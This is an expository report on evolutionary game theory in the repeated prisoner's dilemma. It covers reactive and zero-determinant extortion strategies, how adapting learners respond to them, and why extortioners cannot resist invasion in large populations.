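# Can extortion be evolutionarily stable in repeated games? Reactive strategies that exploit cooperators, and opponents that adapt

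## What are reactive strategies, and what does it mean for one to be evolutionarily stable?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard game-theoretic model of two parties who would both gain from helping each other, but who would each gain more by taking help and giving none. Researchers apply it to animals that trade favours, hosts and their microbes, people, and learning programs. A strategy is a rule that determines what a player does after any history of play. A reactive strategy is one of the simplest kinds, since it depends only on what the co-player did in the last round. Some reactive strategies, called extortioners, make cooperation the co-player's best reply and still take the larger share of the gains. Whether such a strategy lasts depends on what counts as lasting and on how opponents change, both of which can be defined exactly.

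### The game and its repetition

In a single round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive R, the reward, and two defectors each receive P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet once end up with P each, although both would prefer R. Many treatments, among them the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), add the condition R > (T + S)/2, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

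Most of the theory uses a special case, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the co-player a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. The game is additive, meaning that each payoff is the sum of a part that depends on one player's move and a part that depends on the other's. A player's total therefore depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on whether they cooperate in the same rounds.

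Repetition changes the incentives only if the players do not know when the game will end. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) gives the usual argument. If both players know which round is last, both defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterwards. That removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Theorists avoid this by assuming that after each round there is a fixed probability δ of another, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ = 0.9. As δ approaches 1, the game becomes infinitely repeated, and a player's payoff is the long-run average per round.

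The infinitely repeated game has so many equilibria that they don't predict which outcome players will reach. According to the Folk theorem, when δ is large enough, nearly every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least P can arise in equilibrium. These include the payoffs from full cooperation, permanent defection, and many unequal splits. Researchers turned to models of evolution and learning partly to predict which of these outcomes a population would reach.

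### The square of reactive strategies

In *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nowak and Sigmund (1988) described a strategy by three probabilities: y, the chance of cooperating in the first round; p, the chance of cooperating after the co-player cooperated; and q, the chance of cooperating after the co-player defected. They chose probabilities over fixed rules because real interactions are full of mistakes. A value of p = 0.95 can describe a player who deliberately randomizes, or one who always means to return cooperation but fails one time in twenty. In a long game the first move hardly ever matters, as the algebra below shows, so the strategy reduces to the pair (p, q).

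Each pair (p, q) is a point in a square, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. Always defect (ALLD) is the lower left corner, (0, 0), and always cooperate (ALLC) is the upper right, (1, 1). Tit-for-tat (TFT), which copies the co-player's last move, is the lower right, (1, 0). Reverse tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the co-player's last move and fares badly in simulations, is the upper left, (0, 1). A player who tosses a coin every round is at the centre.

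Players on the right-hand edge, where p = 1, always return cooperation, and those higher on the edge forgive defections more often. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) is the point (1, 1 − c/b) on this edge. With b = 3 and c = 1, a GTFT player forgives a defection with probability 2/3. Some authors use the name for every forgiving point on the edge, but in this report it means only (1, 1 − c/b).

The difference r = p − q, the degree of reciprocity, is how much more likely a player is to cooperate after the opponent cooperates than after the opponent defects. It is zero on the diagonal from ALLD to ALLC, where players ignore the opponent's moves. It grows towards the lower right and reaches 1 at TFT.

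Reactive strategies are a small subset of the memory-one strategies, which condition on both players' last moves and so need four probabilities. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is memory-one but not reactive, so it is not a point on the square. A WSLS player repeats their previous move after receiving T or R and switches after receiving P or S, which requires remembering both players' moves.

### Long-run payoffs and the c/b threshold

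Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. Player 1 cooperates with probability p₁ after the rounds in which player 2 cooperated, a share x₂ of them, and with probability q₁ after the rest. So x₁ = p₁x₂ + q₁(1 − x₂). The same reasoning holds for player 2, and collecting terms gives two linear equations:

x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Putting one into the other yields

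x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

and x₂ is the same expression with the labels exchanged. The first move has dropped out, because its effect on later play shrinks by the factor r₁r₂ every two rounds.

The argument fails only when both players have r equal to 1 or −1, as when TFT meets TFT. Two TFT players who open with cooperation keep cooperating until one of them slips. They then take turns defecting, each in response to the other's last defection, and a further slip can leave them both defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use the common solution of keeping p and q a small distance ε away from 0 and 1, which amounts to a small error rate. With any such error rate, however small, two TFT players each cooperate in exactly half of all rounds.

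Player 1 receives b whenever player 2 cooperates and pays c for each act of cooperation, so the payoff is π₁ = bx₂ − cx₁. Replacing x₂ by q₂ + r₂x₁ gives

π₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

Player 1 can influence this payoff only through x₁. Each additional unit of cooperation lowers player 1's payoff by c but brings back r₂ units of cooperation from player 2, worth br₂. Cooperating more therefore raises player 1's payoff if r₂, the co-player's degree of reciprocity, exceeds c/b, and lowers it if r₂ is below c/b. When the two are equal, player 1 earns the same payoff with any strategy, and player 2's strategy is an equalizer.

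In additive games, an opponent with a longer, finite memory cannot do better than this against a reactive strategy by timing its defections. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) prove in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that one can replace any such opponent with one who cooperates at random with the same overall frequency, without changing either side's payoff. Either ALLC or ALLD is therefore always among the best replies.

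Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, so the threshold is 1/3. Player 1 uses (0.9, 0.1) and player 2 uses (0.8, 0.2), so r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.6. Then x₁ = (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.48) = 0.26/0.52 = 0.5, and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Each player earns 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Player 1's payoff as a function of x₁ is 0.6 + 0.8x₁, so always cooperating would raise it to 1.4 and always defecting would lower it to 0.6. If player 2 switches to (0.5, 0.3), with r₂ = 0.2, player 1's payoff becomes 0.9 − 0.4x₁, and always defecting is now better. The two extreme replies compare as follows for other co-players.

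| Player 2's strategy | r₂ | Player 1 always defects | Player 1 always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GTFT (1, 2/3) | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| TFT (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ALLC (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The level of player 1's payoff doesn't determine its slope. ALLC players are the most profitable co-players in the table, but they give player 1 no reason to cooperate. The threshold also doesn't determine player 2's payoff, which is why extortion is possible.

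### Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and neutral stability

Write π(A | B) for what a player earns by using strategy A against a co-player who uses B. A strategy S is a Nash equilibrium here if it is a best reply to itself: π(S | S) ≥ π(M | S) for every alternative M. Lesigang and colleagues show that, for a reactive strategy in the donation game, only two alternatives need checking, ALLC and ALLD. The Nash equilibria form three connected line segments on the square. One runs up the right-hand edge from TFT to GTFT, and players on it cooperate fully with their own kind. Another runs along the bottom edge from ALLD to (c/b, 0), and players on it end up defecting against each other. The third, the slanted line r = c/b, joins GTFT to (c/b, 0) and consists of the equalizers. TFT is a Nash equilibrium only if its players open with cooperation and never err.

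A strategy can be a best reply to itself and still be replaced by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a two-strategy game in which both players get 1 from every pairing, except that two players of the rarer strategy each get 2 when they meet. The common strategy is a Nash equilibrium because a lone deviant also gets 1. But the deviant is at no disadvantage, and once a second one appears, the two do better than everyone else and their strategy takes over.

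The biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter concept in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy or ESS. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave it in the form that later writers use. A strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

1. π(I | I) > π(J | I), or
2. π(I | I) = π(J | I) and π(I | J) > π(J | J).

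When almost everyone uses I, both the residents and the rare mutants who use J mostly meet I, so which strategy does better depends on the payoffs against I. If those are equal, it depends on the payoffs against J. Neutral stability weakens the second condition by also allowing equal payoffs against J, so no rare mutant does better than the residents, but some may do equally well and spread by chance. Every ESS is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

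All three definitions start from π(S | S), the payoff a strategy gets against itself. As a strategy spreads, it meets more copies of itself, so beating other strategies in direct encounters is not enough if it does badly against its own kind. Nowak and Sigmund describe a strategy that does well while rare and then "chokes on its own success".

Members of a population using the reactive strategy (p, q) cooperate with each other at the rate s = q/(1 − r). *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) shows that a mutant whose own rate is s′ earns more than the residents exactly when (r − c/b)(s′ − s) > 0. This is because the mutant earns bq + (br − c)x′, where x′ is how often it cooperates with residents, and x′ exceeds s exactly when s′ does. So mutants that cooperate more among themselves than the residents do can invade if the residents' r is above c/b, and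 mutants that cooperate less can invade if it is below. In the example above, the population using (0.8, 0.2) has s = 0.5 and earns 1 per round, while an ALLC mutant in it earns 1.4.

GTFT is a Nash equilibrium but fails the tie-breaking condition. With b = 3 and c = 1, GTFT players earn 2 from each other, and an ALLD mutant among them also earns 3 × 2/3 = 2. But a GTFT player earns −2/3 against an ALLD player, while two ALLD players earn 0 from each other. ALLD mutants therefore earn more on average than GTFT players at any positive frequency, so GTFT is not even neutrally stable. Against the slightly less forgiving strategy (1, 1/2), an ALLD mutant earns only 1.5. This strategy is neutrally stable among reactive strategies, but it is not an ESS because an ALLC mutant ties with the residents in every encounter.

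Because of such ties, ALLC players can accumulate in a population of (1, 1/2) players by luck alone, and once they make up more than a third of it, an ALLD mutant earns more than 2. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. They use it, building on an argument by Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein about TFT, to show that if players may use any strategy, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no ESS, and a series of neutral mutants can lead a population away from any Nash equilibrium. Under the strict definition, then, extortion cannot be evolutionarily stable, but neither can cooperation. Weaker tests are more informative, namely whether some rare mutant does strictly better than the residents, and how much of its time an evolving population spends near a given strategy.

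Whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable also depends on which mutants a model allows. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2018) compares only five strategies. Among these, WSLS is strictly the best reply to itself whenever b > 2c, so it is an ESS of the restricted game.

### What "adaptive opponent" can mean

The definitions above compare payoffs but don't describe how strategies change. Models of that change fall into three groups. Under mutation and selection, players inherit their strategies, those with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and new strategies arise by mutation, so players don't need to understand the game. Under imitation, a player occasionally compares its payoff with that of another member of the population and tends to copy whoever earns more. Under individual learning, a player compares its own payoff with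 what another strategy would have earned against the same opponents. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) studies selfish learners, who try a strategy close to their present one and keep it if it earns them a higher payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin study gradient learners, who shift p and q a small step in the direction that raises their payoff fastest.

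Results for imitators in a population often fail for selfish learners in a fixed pair, and vice versa, partly because the two compare different payoffs. Imitators copy strategies that earn more than others around them, so a strategy can spread even if it gets ahead by lowering its neighbours' payoffs. A selfish learner considers only its own payoff, and will move towards cooperation with a partner who gains more from it, provided its own payoff rises. The two settings also differ in who plays whom. A strategy that spreads through a single population ends up playing against itself, whereas two learners in a fixed pair may keep different strategies indefinitely. Stability in the pair therefore depends on whether each strategy is a best reply to the other, and the payoff a strategy gets against itself, which is part of the definition of an ESS, has no role.

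The size of mutations also matters. LaPorte and Nowak compare small mutations with mutants drawn from anywhere on the square. When every mutant is very close to the residents, p and q both rise if the population's r is above c/b and both fall if it is below, and the population never crosses the line r = c/b. Mutants from the whole square can move the population across the line in either direction, so it can leave the neighbourhood of ALLD and also return.

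Even when players learn by imitation, the outcome depends on which payoffs they remember. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) examines how forgiving a fully cooperative population can be before a lone defector becomes worth copying. If imitators compare average payoffs, cooperation holds as long as q < 1 − c/(δb), which is close to the familiar GTFT limit when δ is close to 1. If they compare only payoffs from the last round and always copy the higher one, the limit is q < 1 − 1/(2δ). This limit doesn't depend on b or c because the defector's last payoff is either b, which is always more than the cooperators' b − c, or 0, which is always less, so only the frequency of each outcome matters.

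The difference also appeared in their simulations of 100 players with δ = 0.999. At b/c = 3, the players cooperated 52% of the time when they compared averages and 37% when they compared last rounds. At b/c = 10, the figures were 98% and 51%.

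## How can a reactive strategy force an adapting opponent into an unequal split?

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a simple strategy can let one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma impose an unfair division of the gains, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible. A player who uses such a strategy fixes a linear relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the co-player does. This relation gives a selfish co-player a reason to accept the smaller share, though it doesn't compel them to cooperate.

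### Tying the two payoffs together

Suppose player 1 uses a memory-one strategy, and write p(R), p(S), p(T) and p(P) for the chance of cooperating after receiving each of the four payoffs. The strategy is zero-determinant, or ZD, if there are three numbers α, β and γ for which

p(R) − 1 = αR + βR + γ

p(S) − 1 = αS + βT + γ

p(T) = αT + βS + γ

p(P) = αP + βP + γ

The left side of each line is the change in player 1's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. A player who has just received R or S cooperated, so the chance moves from 1 to p(R) or p(S). A player who has just received T or P defected, so it moves from 0 to p(T) or p(P). The right side is α times player 1's last payoff, plus β times player 2's, plus a constant. A ZD player's chance of cooperating therefore changes by an amount that depends linearly on both players' last payoffs.

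Hilbe and colleagues use this to give a short proof that the long-run payoffs obey a linear relation. Let C(n) be the probability that player 1 cooperates in round n, and let π₁(n) and π₂(n) be the two expected payoffs in that round. Averaging the four conditions over the possible outcomes of round n gives

C(n + 1) − C(n) = απ₁(n) + βπ₂(n) + γ

Now add up these equations for the first N rounds. On the left, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave C(N) − C(0), which lies between −1 and 1. On the right is α times player 1's total payoff, plus β times player 2's total payoff, plus Nγ. Dividing by N and letting N grow sends the left side to 0 and turns the totals into long-run averages:

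απ₁ + βπ₂ + γ = 0

Intuitively, player 1's chance of cooperating can't keep rising or falling forever, so its increases and decreases must cancel out on average. These changes are a linear function of the payoffs, so the same linear function of the average payoffs must be zero.

This argument doesn't depend on player 2's strategy, so the relation holds even if player 2 remembers the whole history or switches strategy every round. Press and Dyson proved each case separately. They showed that, for any strategy with a longer memory than player 1's, some strategy with the shorter memory yields the same payoffs. From player 1's side, player 2's use of older history only serves to generate random moves. Rapid switching doesn't break the relation either, because over many rounds it produces the same mix of outcomes as one fixed strategy with averaged probabilities.

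The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's original proof. They wrote any weighted sum of the two payoffs as a ratio of two determinants. One column of the numerator depends only on player 1's strategy. If player 1 meets the ZD conditions, that column equals another one, which makes the numerator zero.

The values of α, β and γ determine what kind of relation player 1 imposes. If α = 0, player 1 is an equalizer and can fix player 2's payoff at any value from P to R. Player 1 cannot fix their own payoff this way. The only strategy that solves the corresponding equations is (1, 1, 0, 0), which always repeats player 1's own last move and so gives no control over the payoffs.

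Extortion comes from setting γ = −(α + β)P and β = −χα, with χ above 1. The relation then becomes

π₁ − P = χ(π₂ − P)

so player 1's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is always χ times player 2's. Extortioners thus control the ratio of the two surpluses, but their size depends on how much the co-player cooperates. If the co-player always defects, both surpluses are zero.

Press and Dyson illustrated this with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the most common values in the literature. An extortioner with χ = 3 can cooperate with probability 11/13 after R, 1/2 after S, 7/26 after T and 0 after P. Against a player who always cooperates, it earns 3.73 and the cooperator earns 1.91. Their surpluses over P are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of 3 to 1.

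This particular strategy is not reactive. The co-player cooperated in both the R and T outcomes, but the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after R and 7/26 after T. Combining the conditions for extortion and reactivity shows that a strategy can meet both with χ above 1 only if R + P = S + T. The donation game always satisfies this equation, but the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not.

### Extortion with a reactive strategy

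In the donation game, a player using the reactive strategy (p, q) cooperates at the rate x₁ = q + rx₂ against every co-player, where x₂ is the co-player's cooperation rate. Both payoffs are linear in these two rates, so the payoffs are also linearly related. Every reactive strategy here is therefore a ZD strategy, as Chen and Fu (2023) prove in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*.

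A reactive extortioner never cooperates after a defection, so q = 0 and x₁ = px₂. The payoffs are then

π₁ = bx₂ − cx₁ = (b − cp)x₂

π₂ = bx₁ − cx₂ = (bp − c)x₂

Their ratio is χ = (b − cp)/(bp − c), whatever x₂ is. Solving for p gives the formula in Hilbe and colleagues:

p = (b + χc)/(c + χb)

At χ = 1 this is p = 1, or TFT. As χ grows, p falls towards c/b without reaching it.

Take b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, so p = 5/7. The strategy satisfies the four ZD conditions with α = 1/7, β = −2/7 and γ = 0, which gives the relation π₁ = 2π₂. Each time the co-player cooperates, they pay 1 and receive 3 in return with probability 5/7, for an average net gain of 15/7 − 1 = 8/7. The extortioner receives 3 and pays 1 with probability 5/7, for an average net gain of 16/7. These are the per-round payoffs when the co-player always cooperates (ALLC), whereas two ALLC players earn 2 each.

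Other replies change the amounts but not the ratio. A co-player who cooperates at random in half the rounds earns 4/7, and the extortioner earns 8/7. A GTFT player cooperates in 7/8 of rounds and earns 1, while the extortioner earns 2. The table shows results for different extortion factors when the co-player always cooperates.

| Extortion factor χ | Chance p of returning cooperation | Extortioner's payoff | Cooperator's payoff | Total |
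|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TFT) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 1.14 | 3.43 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.58 | 0.26 | 2.84 |
| Limit as χ grows | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 |

Extortion reduces the total payoff as well as dividing it unequally. At χ = 2, the extortioner defects against a cooperator in 2/7 of rounds. Each defection raises the extortioner's payoff by 1 and lowers the co-player's by 3. Compared with mutual cooperation, the extortioner therefore gains only 2/7 per round on average, while the co-player loses 6/7. Raising χ from 2 to 10 increases the extortioner's average payoff by another 0.29 and lowers the co-player's by another 0.88.

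ALLC is the best reply because an extortioner's degree of reciprocity r is above the threshold c/b. For a strategy with q = 0, r equals p, and p is above c/b for every finite χ. In the example, the co-player's payoff is (8/7)x₂, which is highest when x₂ = 1.

By the same formula, the co-player gains (b² − c²)/(c + χb) by cooperating in every round, an amount that shrinks as χ grows. At p = c/b the gain is zero, and the extortioner has become an equalizer. Press and Dyson found that, with their payoffs, the extortioner's best possible payoff approaches 13/3 as χ grows, while the co-player's falls towards 1, the payoff for mutual defection. An extortioner therefore has to leave the co-player some gain from cooperating to have any influence.

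Chen and Fu place these strategies on the square of reactive strategies, where those with χ of at least 1 fill a triangle with corners at TFT, GTFT and (c/b, 0). Extortioners lie on the bottom side, from TFT to (c/b, 0), generous strategies on the vertical side, from TFT to GTFT, and equalizers on the slanted side, where r = c/b. Of the three, only extortioners are not Nash equilibria, because the best reply to an extortioner is to always cooperate, and two extortioners earn nothing against each other. This doesn't matter in a fixed pair, where an extortioner never meets another extortioner.

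### What happens when the opponent adapts

An opponent who knows the formula can go straight to ALLC, but most adapting opponents don't know it and change their strategy step by step. Press and Dyson defined an "evolutionary" player as one who adjusts their strategy to raise their own payoff, without considering the other player's payoff or whether that player might also change strategy. Despite the name, this is a single learner facing a fixed opponent, not a population under selection.

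A learner of this kind might start from ALLD, so the first question is whether cooperating a little more pays there. Press and Dyson calculated the learner's payoff gradient at that point. The only probability whose increase matters at first is the chance of cooperating after mutual defection, and its effect on the payoff is

(T − S)(S + T − 2P) / ((P − S) + χ(T − P))

This is positive whenever S + T exceeds 2P. In the donation game it equals (b² − c²)/(c + χb), which is 8/7 in the running example, so a learner who raises this probability from 0 to 0.01 gains about 0.011 per round.

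A learner who takes only small steps could still stop at a local peak, even if its payoff rises at the start. Press and Dyson tested this numerically with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortioner with χ = 5. They ran ten simulations, varying how easily the learner could change each of its four probabilities. In every run, the learner reached the highest payoff available, 1.59, and the extortioner earned 3.94. A much larger number of further runs all ended the same way. Press and Dyson conjectured that a path to the maximum always exists, but did not prove it.

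Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, pointed out that even a proof of this conjecture would not guarantee an extortioner a high payoff. A learner can usually raise its own payoff by changing its strategy in several directions. If one path leads to full cooperation and another to a poor local peak, the extortioner's payoff depends on which path the learner takes. Chen and Zinger therefore set out to prove that every path leads to the maximum.

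Their proof concerns what they call an adapting path, a smooth movement through the space of memory-one strategies that meets three conditions. The learner's payoff rises all the time, the movement takes a finite time, and it ends only where no extension would keep raising the payoff. These conditions exclude a learner that stops early, or whose steps shrink so fast that it never reaches such an endpoint. Otherwise, the learner can change its four probabilities in any order and at any relative speed.

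Chen and Zinger proved that, when 2P < S + T < 2R, every adapting path against a fixed extortioner ends at the highest payoffs for both players that the extortioner's relation allows. Their theorem also covers generous strategies and any other ZD strategy that makes the two payoffs rise and fall together. The payoff condition always holds in the donation game, where S + T = b − c lies between 0 and 2(b − c). It can fail with other payoffs, and Mirani and McAvoy (2021) show in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* that some learners then get stuck.

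The key step is a proof that the learner never lowers its payoff by raising any of its four probabilities of cooperating, whatever their current values. Chen and Zinger showed that the sign of each probability's effect on the payoff depends on factors that are linear in each of the other three. Each factor therefore takes its lowest value at a corner, where every probability is 0 or 1, so checking the corners is enough. Except at a few degenerate points, raising at least one probability strictly increases the payoff, so the learner cannot get stuck at a local peak.

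If the learner is also reactive, the absence of local peaks is easy to verify in the donation game. Suppose the learner uses (p₂, q₂) against the extortioner with p = 5/7. Solving for the learner's rate of cooperation gives the payoff

π₂ = (8/7) × q₂ / (1 − (5/7)(p₂ − q₂))

Raising p₂ shrinks the denominator, so it raises the payoff whenever q₂ is above 0. Raising q₂ increases the numerator proportionally more than the denominator, so it also raises the payoff. The only point where neither can increase is (1, 1), which is ALLC. An extortioner never cooperates after a defection, so a learner who starts at ALLD has to cooperate first and must therefore raise q₂ before p₂.

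A learner that can use any memory-one strategy need not end up at ALLC. Against an extortioner with χ above 1, the theorem guarantees only that the learner ends up always cooperating after its own cooperation, whatever the extortioner did. The learner's chance of cooperating after its own defection can end at any value above zero, because the learner no longer defects once play settles down. Both players then earn exactly what they would if the learner used ALLC.

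Some pairs of strategies have more than one long-run outcome, and the opening moves determine which one occurs. For example, a learner who never stops cooperating, but also never starts cooperating after mutual defection, will stay in mutual defection with an extortioner if play begins there. Chen and Zinger show that such strategies don't trap an adapting learner, since any increase in its chance of cooperating after mutual defection moves play to the better outcome. They also exclude (1, 1, 0, 0), the strategy of repeating one's own last move. Press and Dyson's formulas allow it as a limiting case, but it imposes no relation between the payoffs, and a learner who faces it does best by always defecting.

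The theorem depends heavily on the linear relation. Mirani and McAvoy simulated learners who followed their payoff gradient against all kinds of fixed memory-one strategies. Against strategies that are not ZD, some learners stopped at a local peak even when 2P < S + T < 2R. Under a ZD strategy with a positive relation, any change that raises the learner's payoff also raises the fixed player's. An arbitrary memory-one strategy does not guarantee this. In the donation game, every reactive strategy with r above c/b imposes a positive relation, so the theorem covers them all.

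### Games that may end

Press and Dyson's result and Chen and Zinger's theorem both assume infinitely many rounds. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, proved a similar theorem for games in which later rounds count for less. Each round has δ times the weight of the one before, which has the same effect on expected payoffs as a probability δ that the game continues after each round.

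When future rounds are discounted by a factor δ, the first move affects the payoffs, so a memory-one strategy needs a fifth probability, the chance of cooperating in the opening round. Extortion also becomes impossible if δ is too low. In the donation game, suppose a reactive extortioner opens with defection and then cooperates only after the co-player does, with probability p. Its cooperation rate is x₁ = δpx₂, where x₂ is the co-player's rate, because each response comes one round later and counts for less. The co-player gains from cooperating only if δp exceeds c/b, and p can't be more than 1, so δ must exceed c/b.

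The fifth probability, that of cooperating in the first round, complicates the proof because a learner can sometimes gain by lowering it. The learner still never loses by raising any of the other four. Miyagawa and colleagues show that once those four have stopped rising, the learner gains by raising its first-round cooperation too, and every path ends with it cooperating in every round. Their theorem requires the same payoff condition as Chen and Zinger's, and they leave open what happens when players make mistakes.

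The main numerical example is equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, where the minimum δ is 1/3. One hundred learners started from random strategies at δ = 0.99 and another 100 at δ = 0.34, and all of them ended in full cooperation. The theorems guarantee where a learner will end up but not how soon, and the time varied greatly. In one run at δ = 0.99, against an extortioner with χ of about 2.4, the learner stopped changing after 247 steps. In one run at δ = 0.34, it needed 9,841. The fixed player in that run copied the learner's last move but opened with defection. In such a short game, this variant of TFT is an extreme extortioner, with χ = 133. In units where b = 3 and c = 1, a full cooperator earns only 0.02 per round against it, while the extortioner earns 2.66. The learner still moves towards cooperation, but very slowly, because each step raises its payoff so little.

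Similar behaviour appears in games with more than two moves. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) simulates a market in which firms choose how much to produce. One firm kept a fixed payoff-controlling strategy, while its rival repeatedly changed one of its probabilities by 0.001 to raise its own payoff. The rival's payoff rose towards 0.05405, the value predicted in theory for a firm that always cooperates. This is a numerical illustration, not a proof that every path ends there.

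### Why the extortioner must not adapt

All these results assume that one player adapts while the other's strategy stays fixed. Press and Dyson wrote that an extortioner who faces a simple learner should "go to lunch" and keep playing the same strategy. This advice is good for the extortioner only if they never change their strategy, since the resulting outcome isn't an equilibrium.

Once the learner has become an unconditional cooperator, its degree of reciprocity is 0, which is below c/b, so the extortioner's best reply is ALLD. With b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2, switching to ALLD would raise the extortioner's payoff from 16/7 to 3. Hilbe and colleagues point out that successful extortioners face this temptation because they have turned their opponents into cooperators. If the extortioner switches, the cooperator's payoff drops from 8/7 to −1. A cooperator who is still learning then does better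 by defecting, and both players end up with 0. An extortioner who also follows their own payoff therefore tends to lose the gains from extortion.

An extortioner could change strategy deliberately rather than by following short-term gains, but Press and Dyson advised changing only slowly. A player has to see many rounds to judge how a co-player is responding, and if both change at similar speeds, it is unclear which player is influencing the other.

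A reasoning opponent's best response also depends on whether the extortioner can change. Press and Dyson compared this case to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. In the example, an opponent who refuses to cooperate loses 8/7 per round and reduces the extortioner's payoff by 16/7. Refusing makes sense only if it might persuade the extortioner to lower χ. If the extortioner will never change, the opponent does best to accept the unequal split.

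## Can an extortioner resist invasion in a large population?

Two extortioners earn nothing from each other. This does no harm in a fixed pair, but in a single population, a strategy meets itself more often as it spreads. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) attribute extortion's weakness to this in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*. In a population of extortioners, almost any mutant who cooperates a little does better than the extortioners.

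### Why extortion is not a best reply to itself

Suppose everyone in a large population uses the same reactive extortionate strategy (p, 0), with p strictly between c/b and 1. When two of these players meet, each cooperates only in reply to cooperation, so their long-run cooperation rates satisfy x₁ = px₂ and x₂ = px₁. Together these give x₁ = p²x₁, and since p² is below 1, x₁ must be 0. Even if both open with cooperation, each player's chance of cooperating shrinks by the factor p every round. With p = 5/7, it is about 3% after ten rounds. In the long run both players defect and earn 0.

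A single ALLC mutant among extortioners earns bp − c, which is positive because p is above c/b, and equals 8/7 in the running example (b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2). The extortioners earn 0 from each other, so ALLC is a better reply to extortion than extortion is to itself. Extortion is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, so it cannot meet the stricter conditions for neutral stability or for an ESS.

ALLC is the most profitable invader, but not the only one. A mutant who cooperates with the residents at the rate x′ earns (bp − c)x′, which is positive for any x′ above 0. For a reactive mutant (p′, q′), x′ = q′/(1 − pr′), so every point on the square of reactive strategies can invade except those on the bottom edge, where q′ = 0. Even a mutant who differs from the extortioner only by forgiving one defection in a hundred earns 0.023 per round, while the residents earn 0.

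Occasional mistakes don't protect a population of extortioners from invasion. If extortioners with p = 5/7 cooperate by accident after 1% of defections, they cooperate with each other in about 3.4% of rounds and earn 0.07, while an ALLC mutant among them still earns 8/7.

A higher extortion factor χ slows the invasion by shrinking the ALLC mutant's advantage, but doesn't prevent it. At χ = 100, the advantage is still 0.03. Until mutants replace them, the extortioners earn nothing from each other.

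The same conclusion holds outside the donation game and for extortioners who are not reactive. Suppose two extortioners with factors χ₁ and χ₂ meet, and let s₁ and s₂ be their surpluses over P. One enforces s₁ = χ₁s₂ and the other enforces s₂ = χ₂s₁, so s₁ = χ₁χ₂s₁. Since χ₁χ₂ is above 1, both surpluses are zero and each extortioner earns P. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who replies optimally to an extortioner earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), which exceeds P = 1 for every finite χ.

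By the same argument, extortioners with different values of χ all earn P against each other, so a population's χ can drift up or down by chance.

### The two ends of the extortion segment

The proof needs p to lie strictly between c/b and 1, so the two end points require separate treatment.

At p = 1 the strategy is TFT, which is a best reply to itself only if its players open with cooperation and never err. They then earn b − c each, the most anyone can earn against TFT. Otherwise they earn less, and an ALLC mutant does better. Even when TFT players always cooperate with each other, an ALLC mutant ties with them in every encounter, so TFT is not an ESS.

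Extortioners are vulnerable more because they don't forgive than because they demand too much. A player with p = 0.99 and q = 0 has an extortion factor of only 1.02 and demands almost nothing, yet two such players end up in permanent defection. They earn 0, while an ALLC mutant among them earns 1.97. An extortioner cannot fix this by sometimes forgiving mutual defection, because the ZD conditions set the chance of cooperating after it to exactly zero for every χ.

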